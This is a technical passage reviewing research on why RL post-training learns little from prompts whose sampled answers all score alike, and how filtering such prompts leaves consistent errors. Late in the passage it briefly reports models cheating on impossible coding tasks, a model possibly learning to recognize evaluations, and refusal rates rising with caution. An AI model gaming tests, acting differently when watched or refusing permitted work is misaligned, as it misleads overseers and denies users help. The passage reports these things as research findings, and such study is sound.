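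The proof splits the possible answers into two sets. The first contains the answers whose reward differs from the average by more than some amount c. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, their total probability is at most s²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγs²/c² to the gradient. The other answers all have nearly the same reward. The effects of equal rewards cancel because the softmax cannot raise every answer's probability at once, so only the small differences in reward remain, and these contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c = s^(2/3) makes the two limits 4Lγs^(2/3) and 2Lγs^(2/3), which add up to the bound.

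The bound is loose. In the two-answer model with rewards of 1 and −1, s falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0.2 at p = 0.01. This shrinks the bound to 34% of its value at p = 0.5, while the actual gradient shrinks to 4%. But the bound holds for any language model with a softmax, and it doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient is small whether the answers are uniformly terrible or uniformly excellent.

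Razin and colleagues show that the same limit applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not remove the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so a prompt with a negligible share of the batch's gradient still has a negligible share afterwards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the argument to learned reward models and proves that low reward variance slows improvement even when the reward model ranks answers accurately. For DPO, a comparable bound limits the size of the gradient according to the preference variance.

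### How much this slows real training

Razin and colleagues measured how often this happens in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 for two of the datasets and T5-base, another small language model, for the other five. In three datasets, a considerable number of prompts had almost no variation in reward even though the average reward was poor. These were NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen.

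The answers to these prompts were not necessarily uniform. In examples the researchers examined, the pretrained models often continued the input text instead of carrying out the task. Different continuations earned roughly the same low score, so reward variance was low even though entropy was not, as with the different wrong functions a model gave for STARD10.

The researchers then compared reinforcement learning with SFT. For each prompt, they measured the standard deviation of the reward before training and how much the average reward changed during training. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo, so the average reward tended to change less on prompts where rewards varied little. With SFT, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, both methods had a correlation of 0.72, because most of the low-variance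 prompts there already had high rewards and little room to improve. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning also did worse relative to SFT where low-variance prompts were more common.

Another possible explanation for these correlations is that the gradients were large enough, but the algorithm estimated them badly from a few samples. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then fine-tuned it toward a single label, which for some examples was not one of those it had learned. On these examples, the model started fine-tuning with nearly all its probability on wrong labels, which all had the same reward of −1.

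They did this with a simple network on images of handwritten digits, ResNet18 on small photographs, and BERT-mini on pairs of sentences. In all three cases, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on the low-variance examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. More samples would not have helped, since an exact gradient is what unlimited sampling would give. Reinforcement learning did so on the other examples, and SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds. For a simplified linear model, the researchers also prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to 1/s², while the time for SFT grows at most with the logarithm of 1/s. The times in the two-answer example follow the same pattern.

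Common ways of speeding up training or making it more exploratory did not solve the problem. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101, and an initial phase of SFT raised this to 0.537. None of the other changes beat the default:

| Change to reinforcement learning | Training reward on NarrativeQA |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
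| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT first | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from all prompts, so the low-variance prompts remain just as far behind. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus makes answers more varied, but Razin and colleagues suspect that this rarely helps because there are so many possible texts that added randomness is unlikely to lead toward a good one.

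SFT needed very little data to have this effect. With 1% of the labeled prompts and 40% of the usual training steps, the model went on to reach 96% of the reward that it reached after full SFT. This smaller amount of SFT also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no variation in reward. A model that has been ignoring the task can learn what the task is from a few examples, and that lesson applies to every prompt. So little data probably would not work as well for a set of factual errors, because learning who wrote one novel does little to help the model learn who wrote another.

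The experiments are also old for this field. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are far smaller and weaker than current models, and none of the reward functions came from human feedback. Earlier theoretical work had covered the case where a model gives nearly the same output every time. Razin and colleagues discuss this case but thought it unlikely to matter because language models rarely behave that way. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but Huang and colleagues saw post-trained models repeat the same false names, which suggests that the assumption is less safe for short factual questions today.

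### Problems with no variation in 512 attempts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to what happens when developers leave such prompts in. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They found 190 problems that the model had got right every time or wrong every time, and ran GRPO on these alone. The advantages vanished, as the formula implies, and the KL penalty dominated the update, although its coefficient was only 0.001.

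The researchers conclude that such problems mainly keep the model close to the reference. This may be useful protection when the model always gets a problem right. When it always gets a problem wrong, the reference model gives the same wrong answer, so if training on other prompts began to move the model away from that error, the penalty would resist the change. This second effect is an inference, because the paper doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of problem among the 190.

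### What removing a filter would change

Keeping groups of all-wrong answers in GRPO, or pairs of identical answers in DPO, would not correct any errors. In GRPO, it could also add a KL penalty.

Removing a minimum score gap does recover a useful contrast when the answers in a pair disagree, as when a reward model scores "John le Carré" only slightly above "Ian Fleming". DPO would give such a pair the same starting weight of 1/2 as any other, since that weight doesn't depend on the scores. However, removing the gap also admits pairs in which the wrong answer scores slightly higher.

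Removing a pass-rate filter before reinforcement learning gives the model more chances to answer a prompt correctly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also reports training runs that each used a single problem. The model had failed ten of these problems in all eight of its initial attempts. In three of the runs on those ten problems, the reward stayed at zero, and the model's score on a separate set of mathematics problems ended between 62.8% and 64.0%, compared with 64.0% before training. In four others, the average reward started at 0.00, to two decimal places, and ended at 0.98 or higher. A filter based on eight attempts would have excluded all seven problems. The score on the separate set rose in two of the four successful runs and fell in the other two, so solving the training problem did not always make the model better in general.

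If a model never produces a right answer to a prompt, keeping the prompt is not enough. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their starting model never solved. Methods that gave more frequent rewards, encouraged varied answers or assigned credit more precisely all failed. When they added easier versions of the task to the training data, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the original task. Keeping the hard prompts was worthwhile because training on the easier ones made right answers to them possible. An isolated fact, such as who wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, has no obvious easier version to start from.

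## How often does sampling miss a rare better answer?

If a developer draws eight answers to the Fleming question and all eight name Ian Fleming, the model may never answer "John le Carré", or it may do so once in a hundred attempts. Eight samples are too few to tell which. The difference matters because a model can learn from a right answer it gives only occasionally, provided the answer turns up in a group.

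### The chance that a whole group agrees

Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly, and suppose that the samples are independent. All G answers in a group are right with probability p^G, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that every answer gets the same mark is therefore

P(same mark) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Probability of a right answer | Same mark, G = 2 | Same mark, G = 8 | Same mark, G = 64 | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one right answer |
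|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 43% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 92% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94% | 2,995 |

The column for G = 2 applies to a preference pair made from two samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.01, 98% of such pairs contain no contrast between right and wrong. A group of 64 samples, four times the size used in *DAPO*, still contains no right answer 53% of the time. The last column gives the n for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/p for small p.

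By the same arithmetic, a model that answers a question correctly 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting it wrong eight times in a row, so a short run of failures proves little.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters got only 0.08% of its answers right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, largely because it produced the requested answer tags with no real answer inside them. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer. A different prompt format raised the success rate to 18.3%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 80% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. The true share could be much lower, because 18.3% is an average over easy and hard problems. If the model solved half the problems 36.6% of the time and the other half never, fewer than half the groups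 would be mixed.

Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct solved many of the training problems in MATH at the first attempt, but needed at least eight attempts for more than 28% of them (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026, *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*).

### Repeated passes over the data

Training often uses a prompt more than once. Over E passes with G samples each, the chance of never seeing the right answer is (1 − p)^(E × G), as long as p stays the same. With p = 0.01 and groups of eight, that chance is still 45% after ten passes and falls below 5% only after 38. On average, one group in 13 contains a right answer.

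In practice, p changes during training. A right answer in one group makes another more likely, and training on other prompts can move p in either direction. If that training made the model more certain of Fleming, so that p fell from 0.01 to 0.001, there would be a 92% chance that ten more passes would all miss le Carré. Repeated passes also help only if the prompt is still in the pool. A filter run once before training that requires a right answer among eight samples would remove 92% of prompts with p = 0.01.

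### What remains after successful training

A hypothetical pool of 1,000 prompts illustrates what happens to the errors when such a filter works as intended. The model gives varied answers to 700 prompts and is right half the time on those. It is uniformly right on 240 and uniformly wrong on 60. The developer drops the 300 prompts with uniform answers and trains the model on the other 700 until it answers them all correctly.

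| | Prompts | Expected errors before training | Expected errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied answers | 700 | 350 | 0 |
| Uniformly right | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniformly wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 60 |

Training cuts the error rate from 41% to 6% by removing the errors that were not uniform. It creates no uniform errors, but their share of all errors rises from 15% to 100% because they are the only ones left. Before training, someone who asked the same question several times would usually have seen the answers vary when the model was unreliable. After training, repeating the question no longer exposes errors, because the wrong answers are as consistent as the right ones.

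On the 700 retained prompts, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. That figure doesn't reflect the remaining errors because the filter excludes the prompts where they occur. A separate test set would also omit such errors if the developer filtered it in the same way. An unfiltered test would show 94% accuracy, but the developer would have to sample each question several times to learn that the errors on the other 6% were consistent.

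The example assumes that training on the 700 prompts doesn't change the model's answers to the other 300, and that the model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the 60 prompts it gets wrong. If the model instead had a 1% chance of answering each of those 60 prompts correctly, a filter based on eight samples would keep about 5 of them, and one based on 64 samples would keep about 28.

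### Do hard prompts get a chance to teach the model?

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics problems, three times each. They counted a problem as hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. For 23.5% to 47.2% of the hard problems, depending on the model, at least one of the three runs produced no right answer.

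The model produced some right answers on a further 16.7% to 30.2% of the hard problems, but still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end of training. Chen and colleagues called these problems unlearnable. To test whether right answers were too scarce, they drew 32 samples per problem instead of eight and reused earlier successes, aiming for one right and seven wrong answers in each update. The gap between these problems and other hard ones remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, in groups of 64, did not help much either. They suggested that the model represents these problems in a flawed way, since their gradients had little in common with those from other problems.

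*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, from September 2026, re-examines that claim. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems in five independent runs, with eight samples per prompt, and drew 128 answers per prompt to measure difficulty more precisely. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at a little over a third of the rate for the learnable hard ones.

They also counted how often each prompt produced a mixed group and so contributed to an update. The slow problems averaged 2.14 such updates per run, while the learnable hard problems averaged 3.13. Each of the 156 slow problems in this analysis contributed to an update in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them (22.4%) contributed at least as often as the average learnable hard problem but still improved slowly.

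This rules out the simplest explanation, that these problems improve slowly only because they never produce a usable group. Their right answers may still have taught the model little, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues had a stronger model grade the reasoning behind right answers, and it gave the unlearnable problems markedly lower scores. The later study had no stored answers to check for this.

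The result also doesn't show that sampling rarely misses a prompt completely. Chen and colleagues' definition of "unlearnable" excludes problems that never earned a reward, so the absence of starved prompts among the 156 follows partly from the definition. When the researchers rebuilt the set from 292 hard problems, this exclusion removed 218, each unrewarded in at least one run. In the later evaluation, with 128 samples per problem, 116 of the 218 got at least one right answer. The other 102 got none, but a problem with a 2.3% success rate still has a 5% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

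At ordinary group sizes, which prompts get labeled "hard" can change considerably when the sampling is repeated. The study's model predicts that if a developer twice used eight samples per prompt to select prompts with a success rate of 10% or less, only 63% of the prompts on either list would appear on both. Raising that overlap to 80% would take about 40 samples per prompt, and raising it to 90% would take about 242. These numbers depend on how many prompts have success rates near 10%, so they don't carry over to other models or datasets.

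This instability may matter less for average accuracy than for individual prompts. The researchers compared a filtering rule that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal with one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to measure a difference that small reliably.

### Spending more samples where answers agree

Instead of dropping a prompt after eight answers receive the same mark, a developer can keep sampling. If each attempt has probability p of being right, the first right answer takes 1/p attempts on average, so continuing until one appears takes more attempts on harder prompts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, built a family of methods on this idea. The most accurate version in most of their tests samples in rounds and stops once a prompt has enough right and wrong answers or reaches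 a limit of 32. It then picks four answers for the update, two right and two wrong where possible, and uses all the sampled answers to estimate the average reward.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the adaptive method raised average accuracy on mathematics tests to 47.6%, from 45.3% for GRPO with four samples per prompt. *DAPO*'s filter, which discards uniform groups and draws other prompts, reached 45.9%. GRPO with 16 samples for every prompt achieved most of the improvement, reaching 47.3%, but the adaptive method needed only about 8 to 10 samples per prompt on average. Each of its training steps took 2.8 times as long as with four-sample GRPO. For the 7B model, each step took 1.6 times as long, and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6%.

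Part of that sampling goes to prompts like the question about France. The method looks for wrong answers as well as right ones, so it keeps searching for rare mistakes on problems the model has mastered, and the amount of sampling rose again late in training. A version that looks only for right answers needed less sampling, but its accuracy on the 1.5B model was 46.1%.

AdaRoll-GRPO, a method from Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, keeps the total number of samples fixed and moves them between questions. It begins by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates that estimate after each answer, and uses a precomputed table to choose which question to sample next. The version in their main tests tries to maximize the lowest reward variance in the batch, so it gives priority to questions whose answers have all received the same mark. Accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons with standard versions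 of GRPO, for example from 42.6% to 48.6% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of questions that share a budget, which limits how many questions the method can move samples between.

VIGOR, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, is also adaptive but does nearly the opposite. It draws two answers to every prompt, keeps the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance, and draws four more answers to each of those. Each of two further rounds keeps half of the remaining prompts and doubles the number of new answers per prompt. VIGOR averages eight answers per prompt, but a prompt kept in every round gets 30, while one whose first two answers agree often gets no more during that step.

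Giving up early on prompts that look uniform can be efficient when the goal is average accuracy. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B reached a target accuracy on mathematics with 2.3 times fewer samples than under GRPO. On programming problems, Qwen3-8B matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer samples, and by the end of training it completely solved 45.7% of problems, compared with 44.0% under GRPO.

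To check how many useful prompts VIGOR missed, the researchers drew eight extra answers to each prompt, solely for measurement. Of the prompts set aside after two answers, only 7.9% had high variance. But this check would miss most rare right answers. If the chance of a right answer is 1% (p = 0.01), all eight extra answers would also be wrong 92% of the time, and even one right answer among them would give fairly low variance.

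### When the better answer has almost no probability

Xiong and colleagues argue that uniform groups are an artifact of drawing too few samples, which is true for many prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of problems with one attempt each and 81.3% with 256. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning recalled more right answers than their predecessors when allowed up to 64 attempts per question, but that the gap had narrowed substantially by 256. Many of the right answers were therefore already available before training, though at low probability.

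That still leaves 18.7% of the mathematics problems without a right answer in 256 attempts. A problem with a 1% success rate would go unsolved in that many attempts only 8% of the time, so most of these problems probably have lower rates. Xiong and colleagues' training results don't cover such problems well, because the team first removed every prompt that the model had failed 16 times out of 16. This filter would exclude 85% of prompts with a 1% success rate. Each time one of the remaining prompts came up in training, 32 samples would have only about a 28% chance of including a right answer.

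In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) call a prompt "zero-hit" when no practical number of samples produces the right answer. Their method uses the known right answer to revise a failed attempt rather than relying on more sampling. If each sample has a 0.0001 chance of being right, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one right answer, and if the chance is zero, no number is enough.

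Long searches also require a very accurate judge. Suppose a reward model accepts 1% of wrong answers. Among 299 answers with p = 0.01, about three would be right, and the model would wrongly accept about three others. At p = 0.0001, it would accept about a hundred wrong answers for every right one, and training would mostly reinforce the reward model's mistakes. A program that compares names with an answer key could avoid this on the Fleming question. But if a policy gives an even-handed account of immigration once in a hundred answers, a person or another model has to recognize that answer among the other 99.

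## What is the case for dropping these prompts?

Looking for a rare better answer takes many samples and an accurate judge, so a developer with a fixed budget can usually gain more from prompts where the answers already differ. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measures this on hard problems. When a model solved a problem in one to six of eight attempts, its success rate rose by 16 to 18 percentage points by the next time the problem came up. At the two extremes, it rose by only 5 and 2 points.

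Human judgments are expensive too, and a judgment between two nearly identical answers is wasted. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), researchers had GPT-2-large write two answers to each of 1,000 film-review prompts, but used only 175 of the pairs, picked with a statistical measure of how informative each comparison would be. DPO on those pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model than DPO on pairs picked by the other selection rule they tested.

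Near-ties also add noise because their labels are nearly random. A model may learn little even from a reliable label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes pairs in a coding dataset whose programs do the same thing, where the chosen answer only adds commentary. The developers of the language model LLM-jp-4 avoid such pairs by choosing answers with large differences in score. For safety prompts, they require a gap of at least 1 point and a best answer that scores above 3 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

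### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, turn the argument into a rule for selecting prompts. Let p be the probability that a judge would prefer the first of two answers, calculated from the difference in their scores. Preference variance is the variance of p across pairs of answers that the policy gives to one prompt:

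PVar = Var(p)

Swapping the two answers turns p into 1 − p, so the average of p is always 1/2. PVar is therefore the average squared distance of p from 1/2. It is zero if every answer scores the same and cannot exceed 0.25. If half of a model's answers score 2 points higher than the other half, p is 0.88 or 0.12 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the rest, which gives a PVar of about 0.07.

In practice, the researchers sample five answers per prompt and score them with a separate reward model. If a policy answers the Fleming question with "John le Carré" once in a hundred times, there is a 95% chance that all five samples will name Fleming. The estimated PVar will then be close to zero, unless the reward model scores different phrasings of the same answer very differently.

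The theoretical argument for the rule is a limit on the gradient:

size of the DPO gradient ≤ 8 × β × L × γ × PVar^(1/3)

This is the DPO counterpart of the bound by Razin and colleagues. It uses DPO's constant β and the same L (here the maximum answer length) and γ (how strongly the parameters can affect the logits). The proof follows theirs, except that it sorts pairs of answers by how far p lies from 1/2. Because the limit scales with the cube root of PVar, reducing PVar by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit only by a factor of 10.

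Applying this theorem to real DPO is a problem, however, because its PVar comes from the policy's own implicit reward, β ln(π/π₀), and its proof draws both the "chosen" and the "rejected" answer at random from the policy, with no judge to decide which is which. When DPO starts, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero, every p is 1/2, and PVar is zero for every prompt. The theorem then implies a gradient of zero, which is correct for unlabeled pairs because their random assignments cancel out. But if a judge has marked le Carré as chosen and Fleming as rejected, that pair starts with a weight of 1/2 and a gradient far from zero.

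A second theorem is meant to connect the theory to the reward model's PVar by adding an error term. Part of that term is twice the largest difference between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score. At the start of training, implicit rewards are zero, so any score above 0.125 makes the error term larger than PVar can ever be, and the limit is of little use.

The intuition does hold for the judge's preferences, rather than the policy's. At the start of DPO, a pair's average weight is q − 1/2, where q is the judge's probability of preferring the first answer. The size of the average update is therefore at most 4βLγ times the square root of the variance of q, so the average update is small when the judge is nearly indifferent. This is true only if the labels are as uncertain as the judge. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues always marked the highest-scoring answer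 as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, so q was in effect 0 or 1 however close the scores were. Label noise is therefore a better explanation of their results than vanishing gradients.

For these experiments they divided the prompts in two datasets by PVar and trained two models with DPO on half of the prompts at a time. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length:

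| Model and prompts | High-PVar half | Random half | Low-PVar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The high-PVar half ranked first every time, including with a different value of β. Because the standard errors are 1 to 2 points, that consistency is more persuasive than most of the individual differences.

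But the Llama model scored 24.8% before any of this training. The low-PVar half of UltraFeedback raised that by 10.0 points, which is 88% of the 11.4-point gain from the high-PVar half. The low-PVar half includes many prompts with moderate variance, and those may account for its gain, so the result doesn't show that prompts with truly uniform answers are useful. Still, the experiment supports preferring some prompts over others much better than it supports discarding half of them.

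For the most striking result, the researchers trained the same Llama model on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar, using UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper calls human although GPT-4 produced them. It scored 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset, and also did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests (30.3% against 28.8%). A developer who could pick those prompts in advance would need only a tenth of the labels. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10% of prompts. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on less data, because the model trained on everything had stopped improving about two thirds of the way through.

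### Would a chat benchmark notice the errors?

Guo and colleagues illustrate low PVar with the prompt "Are you an AI assistant?", which a model answers with minor variations of yes. They contrast it with "How to hack a computer?", which can draw anything from instructions to a refusal.

The first prompt looks safe to drop because the usual answer is right. PVar would be just as low if a model claimed to be human every time, and that mistake would matter a good deal to the person asking. It would barely change the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark has 805 general prompts, so one lost comparison lowers the win rate by about 0.12 points, and a model would have to lose 8 to 16 comparisons it used to win before the drop reached one standard error. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, would also have to detect each error. Higher scores are good evidence that a filter improves ordinary chat, but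 they are almost no evidence of whether a model gets a few hundred facts wrong or makes a false claim of identity.

### Filters that remove varied answers

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *R.I.P* that removing the prompts with the largest differences between answers helped, which suggests that varied answers don't necessarily make a prompt useful. They assumed that a vague or garbled prompt leads to very different answers, some of them bad. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers and paired the best with the worst. They kept the prompt only if the worst answer was fairly long and scored fairly well, and the gap between the best and worst was small.

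This left 4,538 of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct scored 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2 (again corrected for length) after training on them, compared with 48.4% after training on all 20,000. For Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, a similar filter on a larger pool raised the score from 54.3% to 67.7%.

The gap contributed little to this. The smaller model already reached 57.1% with only the two conditions on the worst answer. The gap had some effect when used alone. Training on the half of the prompts with small gaps gave 0.185 on a validation set scored by a reward model, compared with 0.180 for the half with large gaps.

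Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, filtered prompts by a third quantity, the average reward of ten sampled answers, and called prompts with a low average difficult. Training an SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on the most difficult quarter of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 24.2%, against 29.5% for equally large sets of easier prompts. Removing the most difficult 30% raised the win rate from 34.4% with the whole dataset to 36.9%, while removing 30% at random lowered it to 33.5%. Removing more than the most difficult 30% lowered the win rate again. The researchers suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to choose how much to remove, which would somewhat exaggerate the gain measured on that benchmark.

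The effect of difficulty depended on the model. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct learned about equally well from difficult and easier prompts (34.3% and 34.8%). Bad chosen answers didn't explain the effect, at least for Tülu. When the researchers took the chosen answers for the hardest prompts from 20 samples instead of 5, the overall result fell slightly.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. PVar describes typical pairs of answers, while *R.I.P* compares the best and worst of 64, so a single bad answer can determine the gap. If one answer in 64 scores 5 points below the others, the gap is 5 but PVar is only 0.007, and a sample of five would miss the bad answer 92% of the time. The PVar test would reject this prompt as too uniform, and *R.I.P* would reject it as too varied.

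The prompts also differ in quality. Two AI judges rated 22.9% of the WildChat prompts as very low in quality, including fragments of film scripts with no request attached. A large gap on such a prompt may only mean that the model had to guess what the user wanted. UltraFeedback is more carefully assembled, so a large gap there is more likely to separate a good answer from a bad one. *When Data is the Algorithm* gives this reading some support, since in most of the datasets it examines, better-written prompts have chosen answers with higher rewards.

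A large gap can also come from a mistake by the reward model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) describes a pair in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favored the right one by 5.5. The paper ranks pairs by the size of the reward model's margin minus the size of the policy's margin, so a pair ranks highly if the reward model clearly separates the two answers and the policy doesn't yet. The bad pair gets only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Training on highly ranked pairs gave better results than selecting by either margin alone. However, the formula doesn't account for whether the reward model or the policy is right. If the policy strongly favored "Ian Fleming" and the reward model strongly favored "John le Carré", the pair would rank just as low.

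For a short factual question with a uniform wrong answer, the disagreement between the three filters hardly matters:

| Filter | Removes prompts with | Effect on the Fleming question |
|---|---|---|
| PVar | Similar scores | Removes it, because the answers score alike |
| *R.I.P* | A large gap, or a short or low-scoring worst answer | Removes it, because the answers are short |
| Difficulty | A low average score | Removes it if the reward model recognizes the error |

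*R.I.P* also removed every prompt that its researchers had classed as unsafe, 12.3% of the original set, because refusals tend to be short and score badly. The researchers suggest that this might make the model safer, but they ran no safety evaluation. The removal also left training without any of the requests that the judge models had declined to help with.

### Do lessons carry over to dropped prompts?

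Dropping a prompt does little harm if training on other prompts corrects the model's answers to it anyway. The best evidence that this can happen for broad habits comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier exists, and a plain retraction earns a higher reward. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers also trained a comparison model with the same amount of compute on standard data only.

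The trained model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built from these conversations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple testing, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The prompts alone did not cause these gains, since the researchers found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations when they kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness.

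Part of the change was greater caution, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But the model also improved on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. They could not rule out that it had learned to recognize tests, although it did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

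Carry-over is therefore a strong reason to drop some prompts about conduct. A model that learns to admit doubt in medical conversations may also admit it elsewhere, including on questions its developers never trained it on. It might become less sure of its answer about Ian Fleming, but learning to admit doubt won't teach it the name of an author it doesn't associate with the book. The study also reports average scores, not how often a behavior that had never varied began to change.

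### Problems that no sample solves

Mathematics and programming offer a more direct test, because researchers can identify the problems a model never solves and check them again after it has trained on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve a "non-trivial fraction" of them early in ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could solve before. Some of the change in both directions is probably sampling luck.

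They also trained only on problems with no right answer among eight samples. The trained model was more likely than the original to solve difficult benchmark problems within 256 attempts. With no right answers to reinforce, training could only have made the sampled wrong answers less likely. Their setup gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so it avoids the zero advantages that GRPO would give these groups. This result is some of the best evidence against discarding all-wrong groups, although it concerns reasoning problems, where a model has many other routes to try.

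Learning carries over best between problems that share a method. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned a graph search task it had been unable to solve after training on easier versions, and they think it had picked up reusable skills such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games. In *DRIVE* (2025), a model's score on one hard programming problem rose from 12% to 36.7% when it trained on that problem with three others, and rose more slowly when it trained on that problem alone. Its score on another of the four stayed at 12.5% throughout.

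Rewarding partial success can also help when an all-or-nothing reward fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming problems that the model never solved completely, so it didn't improve when only full solutions were rewarded. The researchers then trained it first with a reward for each test its program passed. After they switched to rewarding only full solutions, it succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly found the method. Questions with a one-name answer don't allow this kind of partial credit.

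*What Outcome RL Buys* reports the clearest negative result. Further training on 60 of 353 hard problems raised the success rate on those 60 from 10% to 28%, but did not improve results on the other 293 or on a separate test set. Showing the model a teacher's worked solutions raised its success rate on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, but again did not help with similar problems. The habit of finishing an answer, which every problem requires, did carry over to other problems. The researchers leave open whether the gains extended to problems the model could already solve some of the time.

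Training on some prompts can even slow learning on others. *POPE* (2026) describes interference, in which progress on easy problems slows learning on hard ones, especially when the two have little in common. Carry-over from other prompts is therefore a weak reason to drop a prompt about an isolated fact.

### Forgetting what the model already gets right

A pipeline that drops uniform answers also stops training the model on what it does reliably well. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, show the risk of this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used GRPO with mostly the rare ones. At first the network could recognize more images within a given number of attempts. But its error on the common digits rose steadily as training continued,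 and eventually the overall result declined too.

They found the same trade-off in language models. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while long training on hard problems alone let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before but made it worse at easy ones. An aggregate score can hide both effects because the losses offset the gains.

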